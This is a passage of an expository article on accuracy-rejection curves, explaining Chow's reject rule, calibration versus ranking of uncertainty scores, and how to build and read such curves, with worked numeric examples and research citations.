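# Accuracy-rejection curves as a test of uncertainty estimates, from classifiers to decision-making agents

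## Uncertainty scores and the option to withhold a prediction

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate a model is on the items that remain after its least confident predictions are set aside. Machine learning researchers use the curve to test uncertainty estimates, the numbers that indicate how far to trust each of a model's outputs. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed such curves for comparing medical classifiers, arguing that in healthcare, leaving a doubtful sample unclassified is safer than classifying everything. The option to withhold a prediction is older than the curve, and most of the theory behind the curve comes from work on that option.

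The test is indirect because there is nothing to compare the estimates with. A photograph in a test collection has a label, so anyone can check whether a model named the object correctly, but the label doesn't show how sure the model should have been. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that data normally contain no "ground truth" uncertainty, so researchers judge the estimates by whether they improve predictions and decisions. A single case is very weak evidence of whether an estimate is good. If a model gives an answer with 83 per cent confidence and the answer is wrong, the estimate may still have been a good one, since about one in six such answers should be wrong.

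### Scores for a single prediction

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to training examples, each an input paired with its true label. The developers hold back other labeled examples, called the test set, to measure how often the classifier is right on inputs that were not used to fit it. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the label with the highest probability.

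An uncertainty score is a number attached to each prediction, with higher values for less certain predictions. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, remark that much of the literature defines it only informally, as a summary of the input that predicts error. A confidence score is an uncertainty score with the sign reversed.

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest class probability. Another is Shannon entropy, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is zero when one class holds all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. The two scores can rank inputs in opposite orders. For example, with three classes, one input might have probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). One minus the maximum is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the first prediction looks less certain. Entropy is 1 bit for the first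 and about 1.37 bits for the second, so by that score the second looks less certain. If all that matters is whether the chosen label is right, the simpler score is the better choice, because it equals the model's probability that the top class is wrong.

Other scores come from ensembles, which are several models trained on the same task. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) discusses a common formula that splits the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction into the members' average entropy and a remainder that measures how much they disagree. If two members each assign 50% probability to each of two classes, their average entropy is 1 bit and their disagreement is zero. If one member is instead certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second, the averaged prediction is still 50:50, but the members' average entropy is zero and their disagreement is 1 bit.

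With language models, researchers also ask the model to state a probability, or sample several answers and count how many agree.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to use such a score when a classifier may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries no penalty, and a rejection, meaning a withheld prediction, carries a penalty of c whatever the correct answer is. The penalty c might stand for a specialist's time. For example, *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes a second-opinion system that abstains on some cases and asks an expert to double-check them.

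Take one input x and write p(y | x) for the true probability that its label is y. Predicting y is wrong with probability 1 − p(y | x), and that is also its expected cost, so the cheapest class to predict is the most probable one. Call the probability of that class p*. The choice is now between an expected cost of 1 − p* for predicting and a certain cost of c for rejecting. Predicting is at least as cheap when

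1 − p* ≤ c, that is, when p* ≥ 1 − c,

and rejecting is cheaper otherwise. The overall expected cost is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input leaves the cost of every other input untouched. Making the cheaper choice input by input therefore minimises the total.

With c = 0.2, an error is as bad as five rejections and the threshold is 0.8. If the most probable diagnosis for a scan has probability 0.95, predicting has an expected loss of 0.05, against 0.2 for rejecting, so the classifier should predict. At 0.6, predicting has an expected loss of 0.4, so the classifier should reject, even though its best guess is more likely right than wrong. At exactly 0.8 the losses are equal and either choice will do. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the classifier only needs to know whether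 the top probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They keep c below 0.5, so that rejecting is always better than making a prediction with less than an even chance of being right. With K classes, the top class always has probability at least 1/K, so if c is above 1 − 1/K the classifier should never reject.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a scoring scheme for language models that leads to the same rule. Each question states a confidence target t, and the model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p exceeds (1 − p) · t/(1−t), which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, and the threshold is the same as the one above for c = 0.2. Ordinary benchmarks have no such penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*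 (Ravikumar, 2026) lists four familiar benchmarks that give no credit for declining, including the multiple-choice test MMLU, where a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average and an abstention scores 0. This scoring sets c equal to 1 in Chow's terms, so a model that maximises its score should never abstain.

### Estimated probabilities

The derivation uses the true probability p*, which is unknown in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that estimates of class probabilities can be unreliable when the model has the wrong form or, as with deep neural networks, is highly flexible. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows how estimation errors affect Chow's rule. In its two-class example, the estimates are too high for the first class and too low for the second where the classes overlap. A single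 threshold then accepts some inputs assigned to the first class that it should reject, and rejects some belonging to the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects one error but worsens the other, so recovering the best decisions requires a separate threshold for each class.

Fumera and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each class on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland, with five classes of ground, and got higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20 per cent. The comparison favours their method because they chose the thresholds on the test data, and five adjustable thresholds will tend to fit any given data better than one. The argument from the overlapping classes does not depend on this result.

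Language models pose a further difficulty because they may not apply a threshold stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a version of the marking rule in which an abstention earns t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Poor probability estimates cannot fully explain this result. In a separate probe, Moon supplied the probability that the answer was correct, so the model had only to compare two numbers. The response to the threshold was still only 0.037, on a scale where 1 means full compliance and 0 means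 no response.

These models are small, so the result does not show a limit on language models in general. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as t rose, although all four would have scored better at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 by abstaining every time. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to adapt their decisions to the stated target. The alternative is to apply the threshold to the model's confidence score externally instead of letting the model decide. Moon tried this too, after rescaling the scores using questions with known answers. With an external threshold, coverage (the share of questions answered) cannot rise as t rises. The quality of the decisions still depended on the rescaling. When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of trivia questions and applied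 it to another, the external threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than offering the model the "I abstain" reply.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can differ from the true probabilities in two largely unrelated ways, through poor calibration and poor ranking. Scores are well calibrated when stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so 70% of predictions made with confidence 0.7 should be correct. Ranking is the order of predictions by uncertainty, and it is good when errors tend to have higher uncertainty scores than correct predictions. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC of errors, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting half.

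Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten test items right, with a confidence of 0.7 on each. It is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence equals its base accuracy (the accuracy when nothing is rejected). But its confidence is useless for choosing which items to reject, because all ten tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Three items would have to be rejected at random, which leaves the expected accuracy on the rest at 0.7. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a simpler example, a constant prediction of 0.5 that is perfectly calibrated but no better than a coin toss at telling two classes apart.

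Now let the confidence be 0.99 on the seven correct items and 0.95 on the three errors. These scores are badly calibrated, since the predictions at 0.95 are never right, but they rank the items perfectly, and rejecting the three lowest removes every error. Which classifier is more useful depends on how the operator decides which items to reject. With c = 0.2 and a fixed threshold of 0.8, the operator rejects all ten items under the constant, calibrated scores, for a total loss of 2, and none under the overconfident scores, for a loss of 3 from the three errors. If the operator instead rejects the three least confident items, the loss is 0.6 with the overconfident scores and 2.7 in expectation with the constant ones.

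*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) gives a short proof that a classifier with calibrated probabilities which abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, say 0.8, will be right at least 80 per cent of the time when it does make a prediction. This doesn't guarantee any minimum number of predictions, and the constant classifier above meets the condition by always abstaining. Calibration also doesn't supply the probabilities that Chow's rule requires, because it is an average over all inputs that share a confidence value, and the rule needs the probability for each individual input.

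Franc and colleagues prove that, to achieve the lowest error at a given coverage, a score only has to rank inputs by their true expected loss. They call such a score proper. Errors in the probabilities that preserve this ranking do no harm, because the operator can move the threshold to compensate. The errors in the overlapping-classes example do harm, because inflating one class and deflating the other changes how inputs from the two classes rank against each other. An accuracy-rejection curve also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration.

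Improving calibration need not make scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports on temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, large enough to pull confidence on all questions down towards the average accuracy, which moved the model some way towards the constant classifier. The calibration error fell, but the scores remained poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

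### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A score of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Even the best model of a fair coin can give heads only a 50 per cent probability, and more data about the coin will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of someone who must say whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili may be just as unsure as they would be about the coin, but a dictionary would remove the doubt.

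Chow's rule doesn't use the distinction, because the expected loss from a prediction depends only on its probability of being correct. The distinction matters when someone has to handle the rejected items, because a Swahili speaker could help with the word but no one could help with the coin.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss is random only relative to a model that leaves out the coin's physical state, and that full knowledge of that state would make the uncertainty epistemic. The common definition of "epistemic" as "reducible with more data" also has exceptions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data of the usual sort reduces the uncertainty,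 but one observation obtained by different means removes it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, one making an outcome certain and the other making it impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum when measured by disagreement between the hypotheses, but close to the minimum when measured by the number of hypotheses remaining.

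### Agents

Everything so far concerns separate predictions. An agent is a system that takes one action after another, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A run (also called a trajectory or an episode) is one complete attempt at a task, and the return is the total reward collected over a run. The counterpart of rejection is deferral, in which the agent hands a decision to a person or a stronger model. Chow's derivation relied on the fact that withholding one prediction doesn't change the other inputs, but deferring an action may change the situation the agent faces at every later step.

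## How an accuracy-rejection curve is built and read

When predictions don't affect one another, building the curve takes only sorting and division, given a prediction and an uncertainty score for each test item. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the n test items by uncertainty, abstain on the k most uncertain, compute the accuracy on the rest, and repeat with a larger k. The curve plots each accuracy against the share of items rejected.

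In symbols, number the items from most to least confident, and let aᵢ be 1 if prediction i is right and 0 if it is wrong. After k rejections the rejection rate is k/n, and the retained accuracy is

A(k) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ₋ₖ) / (n − k).

Accuracy at each point on the curve is the number of correct predictions kept divided by the number of items kept, not by the size of the test set. Fumera and colleagues write this as a conditional probability, P(correct | accepted) = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error)). Rejecting a correct prediction removes it from both the numerator and the denominator, so it earns no credit and no direct penalty.

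### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions. From most to least confident, they are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Rejection starts with the least confident prediction, the last in the list.

| Items rejected | Right / kept | Retained accuracy | Random curve | Oracle curve | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
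| 1 | 7/9 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6/8 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6/7 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

Retained accuracy rises overall but dips at two, four and five rejections. Each dip comes from rejecting a correct prediction while a more confident error remains. If m items remain with accuracy A, rejecting an incorrect prediction raises A by A/(m − 1), and rejecting a correct one lowers it by (1 − A)/(m − 1). The steps grow as m shrinks, so rejecting the first error adds 0.08 and rejecting the last adds 0.20.

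Small dips are normal, since even a good score ranks some correct predictions below some incorrect ones. On a test set of 10,000 items, a single rejection hardly moves the curve, so a visible decline means that the score ranked many items badly. Curves from small data sets can dip even when averaged over many splits. Hühn and Hüllermeier, in *FR3* (2009), tested a rule-based classifier on 30 data sets, splitting each into training and test items 100 times. On a set of 52 squash harvests, accuracy rose from 74.8 per cent with nothing rejected to 78.7 per cent at 81 per cent coverage, then fell to 76.7 per cent when a quarter of the items remained. A quarter of 52 is 13 items, too few to tell whether the fall came from bad ranking or chance.

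Two reference curves help in reading the result. The random curve is the average result of rejecting items at random. It is flat at the base accuracy because a random subset is, in expectation, as accurate as the whole. The curve for any single random ordering varies around that line. In the example, one random ordering in six would leave four predictions, all of them right, after six rejections, so the 1.00 in the last row is weak evidence that the score is better than random.

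The oracle curve is produced by rejecting every wrong prediction before any correct one. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) calls the score that gives this ordering optimal in hindsight, because constructing it requires the labels. The curve depends only on the base accuracy. At rejection rate r, it equals the base accuracy divided by 1 − r until all the errors have been rejected, and 1 after that. In the paper's example, a classifier with an error rate of 0.29 would reach zero error at a coverage of 0.71 under this ordering.

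At three rejections, the oracle's accuracy is 1.00 and the example classifier's is 0.86, because the classifier's error in fifth place is still among the seven items kept. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that an error near the top of the ranking adds to the risk at many coverage levels. In the table, the error in fifth place lowers accuracy in six rows, while the error in tenth place lowers it only in the first.

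The last two columns convert the curve into a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the average loss on the kept items) against coverage. Franc and colleagues define this curve by taking the i most confident items, for each i from 1 to n, and pairing the coverage i/n with the average loss on those items. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, selective risk is one minus retained accuracy. The point at rejection rate 0.3 and accuracy 0.86 becomes the point at coverage 0.7 and risk 0.14. The two plots contain the same information, but a good risk-coverage curve is low, and its left end corresponds to heavy rejection.

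### Ties and the end of the curve

Sorting by confidence doesn't determine the order of predictions with equal scores. Suppose the last three predictions in the example (wrong, right, wrong) all had the same confidence. Their order might then depend only on the order of rows in a file. After two rejections, the retained accuracy would be 0.88 if the right prediction was the one kept from the three, and 0.75 otherwise.

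*ShiftGuard* (2026) instead averages over all possible orders of the tied items. Suppose t items containing e errors come before a tied group of g items containing b errors. The expected error rate after admitting j of the tied items is then (e + jb/g)/(t + j). With t = 7, e = 1, g = 3 and b = 2, the retained accuracies after zero to three rejections are 0.70, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, so the dip at two rejections disappears.

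Tied confidence scores are common, especially at exactly 0 or 1. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), one implementation treated every tied item as a separate decision, which added considerable noise to the curve. Plotting a point only where the score changes avoids this.

When every item is rejected, the accuracy formula gives 0/0, and authors handle this differently. Nadeem and colleagues set the accuracy there to 1, so all their curves meet in the top right corner. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the range of rejection rates usually stops short of 100 per cent. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its risk-coverage curve at a coverage of 1/n, where one of the n items remains.

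The choice can make a bad score look good. If a classifier gives every item the same confidence, the operator can only keep all of them or none, so the only measured point is the base accuracy of 0.70. A straight line from that point to an accuracy of 1 at full rejection passes through 0.85 at 50% rejection, even though the score holds no information. *A Call to Reflect* found a similar fault in a second implementation, where the risk dropped to zero after the last measured step. The paper's correction keeps the risk at its last measured value down to zero coverage, which would give the constant-confidence classifier a flat line.

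Even with a sensible endpoint, the far right of the curve is computed from very few items. Hühn and Hüllermeier left out results based on fewer than ten items.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that some rejectors have no adjustable rejection rate, only a related setting such as the penalty for a rejection, so researchers plot performance against that setting. When the predictor and rejector are trained together, each new rejection rate may require retraining the model.

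### Fractions and thresholds

A similar-looking plot has a confidence threshold on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of predictions above that threshold on the vertical axis. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) object that such plots rely too much on calibration. Models whose confidences have different scales keep different numbers of predictions at the same threshold, so the plot compares accuracies on groups of different sizes.

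Suppose two models both give the ten answers in the table, in the same order of confidence. Their accuracy-rejection curves are identical, even if the first model has four confidences above 0.9 and the second has ten. At a threshold of 0.9, however, the first model's accuracy is 1.00 on four items, and the second's is 0.70 on ten.

Hühn and Hüllermeier plotted accuracy against a threshold, and their results show that two uncertainty scores can keep very different shares of the items at the same threshold. One score measured conflict (the rules support two classes at once) and the other ignorance (the rules support neither). On data about eucalyptus trees, a threshold of 0.2 gave an accuracy of 81.0 per cent with the ignorance score and 66.2 per cent with the conflict score, but the ignorance score kept 40.4 per cent of the items and the conflict score 91.6 per cent. At thresholds where each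 kept a little over a fifth of the items, the accuracies were much closer, at 92.9 and 89.5 per cent. On the iris data, the ignorance score was ahead by 99.8 to 99.7 per cent at the strictest threshold, but most operators would prefer the conflict score there because it kept 80.3 per cent of the items, compared with 28.6 per cent for the ignorance score.

Ashukha and colleagues recommend rejecting by number of items instead, which makes the curve less sensitive to temperature scaling. Some sensitivity remains because, with three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the inputs. Scaling also matters when results from several models are pooled. The Pap smear study rescaled confidences separately in each of five rounds of cross-validation, in which a model trains on four fifths of the data and makes predictions for the rest. Sorting all the predictions together mixes scores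 from five different scales, and the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the average area over the five rounds.

A deployed system still needs a threshold, because items usually arrive one at a time and the least confident fifth cannot be identified until all of them have arrived. The operator can set the threshold at the score of the least confident item kept in the test set, but it may reject a different share of new data. *ShiftGuard* adds that results at a fixed coverage describe the ranking on the test set and do not validate a threshold for deployment.

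### Comparing classifiers

The plot is older than its present name. Fumera and colleagues used it in 2000 for their farmland images and credited the "accuracy-reject plane" to a 1994 paper by Battiti and Colla. By 2009 Hühn and Hüllermeier were referring to "so-called accuracy-rejection curves", as if the term were already in use. Nadeem and colleagues formally defined the curve in work they presented at a workshop in September 2009.

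They wanted to test the common assumption that the best classifier without rejection is also the best with it. They worked in microarray analysis, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample, often with fewer than 100 samples available. They compared five standard methods: two support vector machines (one linear, one with a curved "radial" boundary), linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, and random forests. Because real samples were scarce, most experiments used simulated data, with 50 to 200 training samples and 10,000 test items. They averaged each curve over 100 repetitions.

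In one simulation, the radial support vector machine had a base accuracy of about 87 per cent and the random forest 85 per cent, but the random forest was more accurate at a rejection rate of 50 per cent. Nadeem and colleagues call such curves crossing. Diverging curves start almost together and separate as the rejection rate rises, while evenly spaced curves stay about the same distance apart. Across 90 experiments, the researchers report crossing curves 43 times, diverging curves 64 times and evenly spaced ones 22 times. The counts sum to more than 90 because five classifiers form ten pairs, so one experiment can show several relations.

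Base accuracy reliably shows which of two classifiers is better only when their curves are evenly spaced. When the curves diverge, the classifiers can have similar base accuracy even though one is clearly better after rejection. When the curves cross, the classifier with the higher base accuracy is less accurate at every rejection rate beyond the crossing.

It is harder to say how often this matters, because the counts are of experiments and don't give the share of classifier pairs that cross. The counts also depend heavily on the kind of data. The 72 purely synthetic experiments produced 40 of the crossings and only 12 of the evenly spaced cases. The other 18 experiments, two of which have no results, used data simulated from patients' measurements. Evenly spaced curves were the most common result in that group, with 10 cases against 3 crossings and 5 divergences.

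Curves also crossed on two of the three real data sets, but these covered only 77 and 62 people. When half of the 62 are rejected, one person changes the accuracy by about three percentage points, and repeated resampling smooths the curves without adding more people. Some crossings also occurred at rejection rates that few operators would accept. In one simulation, linear discriminant analysis overtook the linear support vector machine at 45 per cent rejection, while Fumera and colleagues regard rates up to 20 per cent as usually the most relevant in applications. The simulations still refute the assumption as a general rule, because their large test sets make chance an unlikely explanation for the crossings.

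### Choosing a model from the curve

To meet a required accuracy, an operator draws a horizontal line at that accuracy and picks the classifier that reaches it at the lowest rejection rate. If the staff can handle only a certain rejection rate, the operator draws a vertical line there and picks the classifier with the highest accuracy on that line.

A second classifier illustrates both readings. It gets its six most confident predictions right and the other four wrong, so its base accuracy is 0.60, against 0.70 for the classifier in the table. If staff can review only one item in ten, the first classifier is better, with a retained accuracy of 0.78 against 0.67. The two have the same retained accuracy at rejection rates of 20 and 30 per cent. If the task requires an accuracy of 0.90, the second classifier reaches it by rejecting four items, while the first must reject six.

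Nadeem and colleagues left costs to future work, but the average cost can be calculated from the curve. With Chow's cost c for a rejection and a cost of 1 for an error, the average cost per item at rejection rate r is (1 − r)(1 − A) + cr, where A is the accuracy on the retained items at that rate. For c = 0.2, the first classifier's lowest average cost is 0.12, at six rejections. The second classifier has a lower base accuracy, but its lowest average cost is 0.08, at four rejections.

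Because its curve dips, the first classifier meets an accuracy requirement of 0.85 at three rejections, fails it at four and five, and meets it again at six. The accuracy at a local peak is partly due to chance, so an operator who picks a rejection rate there should check it on items not used to choose it.

### Squared error, precision and recall

Accuracy suits tasks where a prediction is either right or wrong. For numerical predictions, such as a temperature, Hendrickx and colleagues describe curves that plot a risk instead, such as the mean squared error of the kept items, where lower is better. A single large miss can dominate such a curve. If four predictions are off by 1, 1, 2 and 6 degrees, the mean squared error is 10.5, and rejecting the worst prediction cuts it to 2. The oracle curve generally keeps falling as rejection continues, whereas a classifier's oracle error reaches zero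 at a rejection rate fixed by its base accuracy.

Accuracy can also mislead when one class is much more common than the other. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) proposes plotting precision or recall on the kept items instead. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, TP/(TP + FN). Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives among the kept items.

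One test of the curves used data from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As the rejection rate became high, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. When at least 80 per cent of patients were kept, the precision curve resembled the accuracy curve, but the recall curve had a different shape.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 patients, 10 have a malignant tumour. The classifier finds 6 of them, misses 4 and raises 4 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.92 and its precision and recall are both 0.60. It is most confident about benign cases, so rejecting the 40 least certain predictions removes most of the malignant cases. Among the 60 patients kept, it finds 1 malignant tumour, misses 2 and raises 1 false alarm. Accuracy rises to 0.95, but precision falls to 0.50 and recall to 0.33.

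Fischer and Wollstadt conclude that accuracy overstates performance at low coverage. They are right about the cases the classifier decides alone, but recall can fall without more patients going undiagnosed. In the example, the classifier misses four malignant tumours before rejection and two after it, and the other seven patients with malignant tumours go to a doctor. Recall on the kept items excludes those seven, so an operator who sends rejected cases to a specialist should also count the positives missed across the whole test set.

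## When the curve reflects the quality of the uncertainty score

An operator who picks a classifier by its accuracy-rejection curve is judging the predictions and the uncertainty score together. Judging the score alone takes more care, because the curve can rise even if the score is mediocre, and an inaccurate classifier can have a low curve even if its score is excellent.

### Why the curve rises

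Let a(u) be the probability that a prediction with uncertainty score u is right, and suppose the operator keeps every item whose score is at most t. In a large population, let f(u) be the density of the scores and C(t) the coverage, so that C grows at the rate f(t) as t increases. Correct predictions among the kept items make up a share C(t) · A(t) of the population, where A(t) is the retained accuracy:

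C(t) · A(t) = ∫ a(u) f(u) du, over all u ≤ t.

Differentiating both sides gives f · A + C · A′ = a · f, and therefore

A′(t) = (f(t) / C(t)) · (a(t) − A(t)).

Rejecting more items means lowering t. The accuracy-rejection curve therefore rises at a threshold exactly when a(t) is below A(t), meaning that the items at the threshold are less likely to be right than the kept items are on average. As a function of the rejection rate r, the curve has slope (A − a)/(1 − r). For a single item in a finite test set, a is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the step sizes in the ten-item example.

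If accuracy a(u) falls steadily as uncertainty u grows, every kept item is more likely to be right than the items at the threshold t. The average accuracy of the kept items is then above a(t), so rejecting the items at the threshold raises that average. The curve must therefore rise everywhere, apart from chance dips in a finite sample.

A curve can also rise when the score puts some items in the wrong order. Suppose a score sorts the items into four equal groups whose accuracies, from most to least confident, are 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60. Rejecting the groups one by one, starting with the least confident, gives retained accuracies of 0.763, 0.817, 0.825 and 0.950. The curve rises at every step, but swapping the two middle groups would correct their order and raise the accuracy at 50 per cent coverage from 0.825 to 0.875. Plotting C · A against coverage reveals the mistake, because the slope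 of that plot is a(u). The four groups add 0.238, 0.175, 0.200 and 0.150 to C · A, whereas with a well-ordered score these additions would never increase.

### Proper scores

Even when a(u) falls steadily, a better score may be possible, because a(u) is an average over all inputs that share the value u. For example, a score might have only two values. Of the inputs with the lower value, half have a 0.99 chance of a correct prediction and half have a 0.71 chance, for an average of 0.85. All inputs with the higher value have a 0.75 chance. The average falls from 0.85 to 0.75 as it should, but the inputs at 0.71 should be rejected before those at 0.75.

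A proper score, as Franc and colleagues define it, ranks inputs by their expected loss, which for 0/1 loss is the chance of an error. This ranking is the right standard for three kinds of operator. One assigns a loss to each rejection, as Chow did. Another sets a maximum error rate on the kept items and wants to keep as many as possible. A third caps the share of rejections and wants the fewest errors among the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that all three should choose the label with the lowest expected loss and reject the inputs where even that loss is highest. If many inputs are exactly at the threshold, the operator may have to reject a random subset of them to meet the limit.

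For a given set of predictions, a proper score produces the highest possible curve. A test set can show that one score's curve lies above another's, but not that a score is proper, because that would require knowing the true error probability of each input.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) calls the setting a natural testbed for uncertainty estimators. Whether the higher curve belongs to the better estimator depends on six conditions.

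### Condition 1: the scores belong to the same predictor

When two uncertainty scores come with different predictors, the worse score can have the higher curve because its predictor is more accurate. Suppose one classifier gets 95 of 100 items right and its score is no better than chance, so its expected curve is flat at 0.95. Another gets 80 right, and its 20 least confident predictions include 15 of its 20 errors. Rejecting those 20 predictions raises its accuracy to 75 of 80, or about 0.94, which is still below 0.95.

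*Towards Better Selective Classification* examines neural networks that decide when to abstain using either a separate selection output or an extra "abstain" class. It attributes their strong results to training that happened to produce a better classifier. Rejecting inputs based on the classifier's ordinary scores worked better than using the selection output or the "abstain" class.

The cleanest way to compare uncertainty scores is to compute them all for one frozen predictor. *ShiftGuard* did this with five scores on an image classifier that was right on 92.9 per cent of test images. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for the highest class probability, but 0.822 for a score based on how far an image's internal representation lies from typical examples of the predicted class. The predictions were identical, so the difference comes from the scores, although it was measured in only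 one training run on one data set.

That remedy isn't available for ensembles, because they change the predictions along with the scores. Researchers can instead compare each curve with its own random and oracle curves, which partly accounts for base accuracy. An operator choosing a whole system needs no correction, since the predictor and the score will be used together.

### Condition 2: only the ordering matters

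The curve does not measure calibration, so a model with confidences from 0.60 to 0.80 can have the same curve as a badly overconfident one with confidences from 0.990 to 0.999.

What an uncertainty score needs to do depends on how people use it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) distinguishes systems that show their uncertainty to a clinician from systems that use it only to reject cases. Clinicians need a number they can interpret, whereas a rejection system only has to separate the more accurate predictions from the less accurate ones.

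Corrections for calibration sometimes change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a three-class example for temperature scaling. At a temperature of 1, the confidences for two inputs are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, because the raw scores have to be finely balanced. Histogram binning loses more of the ranking because it replaces every confidence in an interval with one value, which leaves all the inputs in that interval tied.

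Measures of calibration and ranking can be nearly unrelated in practice. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) tested nine ways of scoring uncertainty on a classifier that separates simple from complex sentences in five languages. The rank correlation between the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and the AUROC of errors was between −0.17 and 0. Another calibration measure, the slope from regressing correctness on confidence, had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.59 with the AUROC. Some correlation is expected here because a score unrelated to correctness has a slope of zero and so fails on both measures.

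### Condition 3: the plotted loss is the loss that matters

An uncertainty score can suit one loss function and not another. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 patients: 4 missed tumours, each with a loss of 20, and 6 false alarms, each with a loss of 1. The operator rejects the 10 predictions with the highest uncertainty. With one score, these include 5 of the false alarms, and accuracy on the remaining patients is 85/90, or 0.944. With another, they include 3 of the missed tumours, and accuracy is 83/90, or 0.922. The accuracy-rejection curve is higher for the first score at this point, but the remaining errors have a total loss of 81 with the first score and 26 with the second.

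The fix is to plot the average loss on the kept items. The best score then ranks patients by expected loss rather than by the chance of an error. This requires an agreed loss for each type of error, which many research data sets lack. Rabanser and Papernot note that their analysis of how far a curve falls short of the ideal covers only 0/1 loss.

### Condition 4: the test items come from the population of use

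A curve describes how the score ranks the test items. On other items, the same score may rank errors poorly against correct predictions, even if the predictor's accuracy hardly changes.

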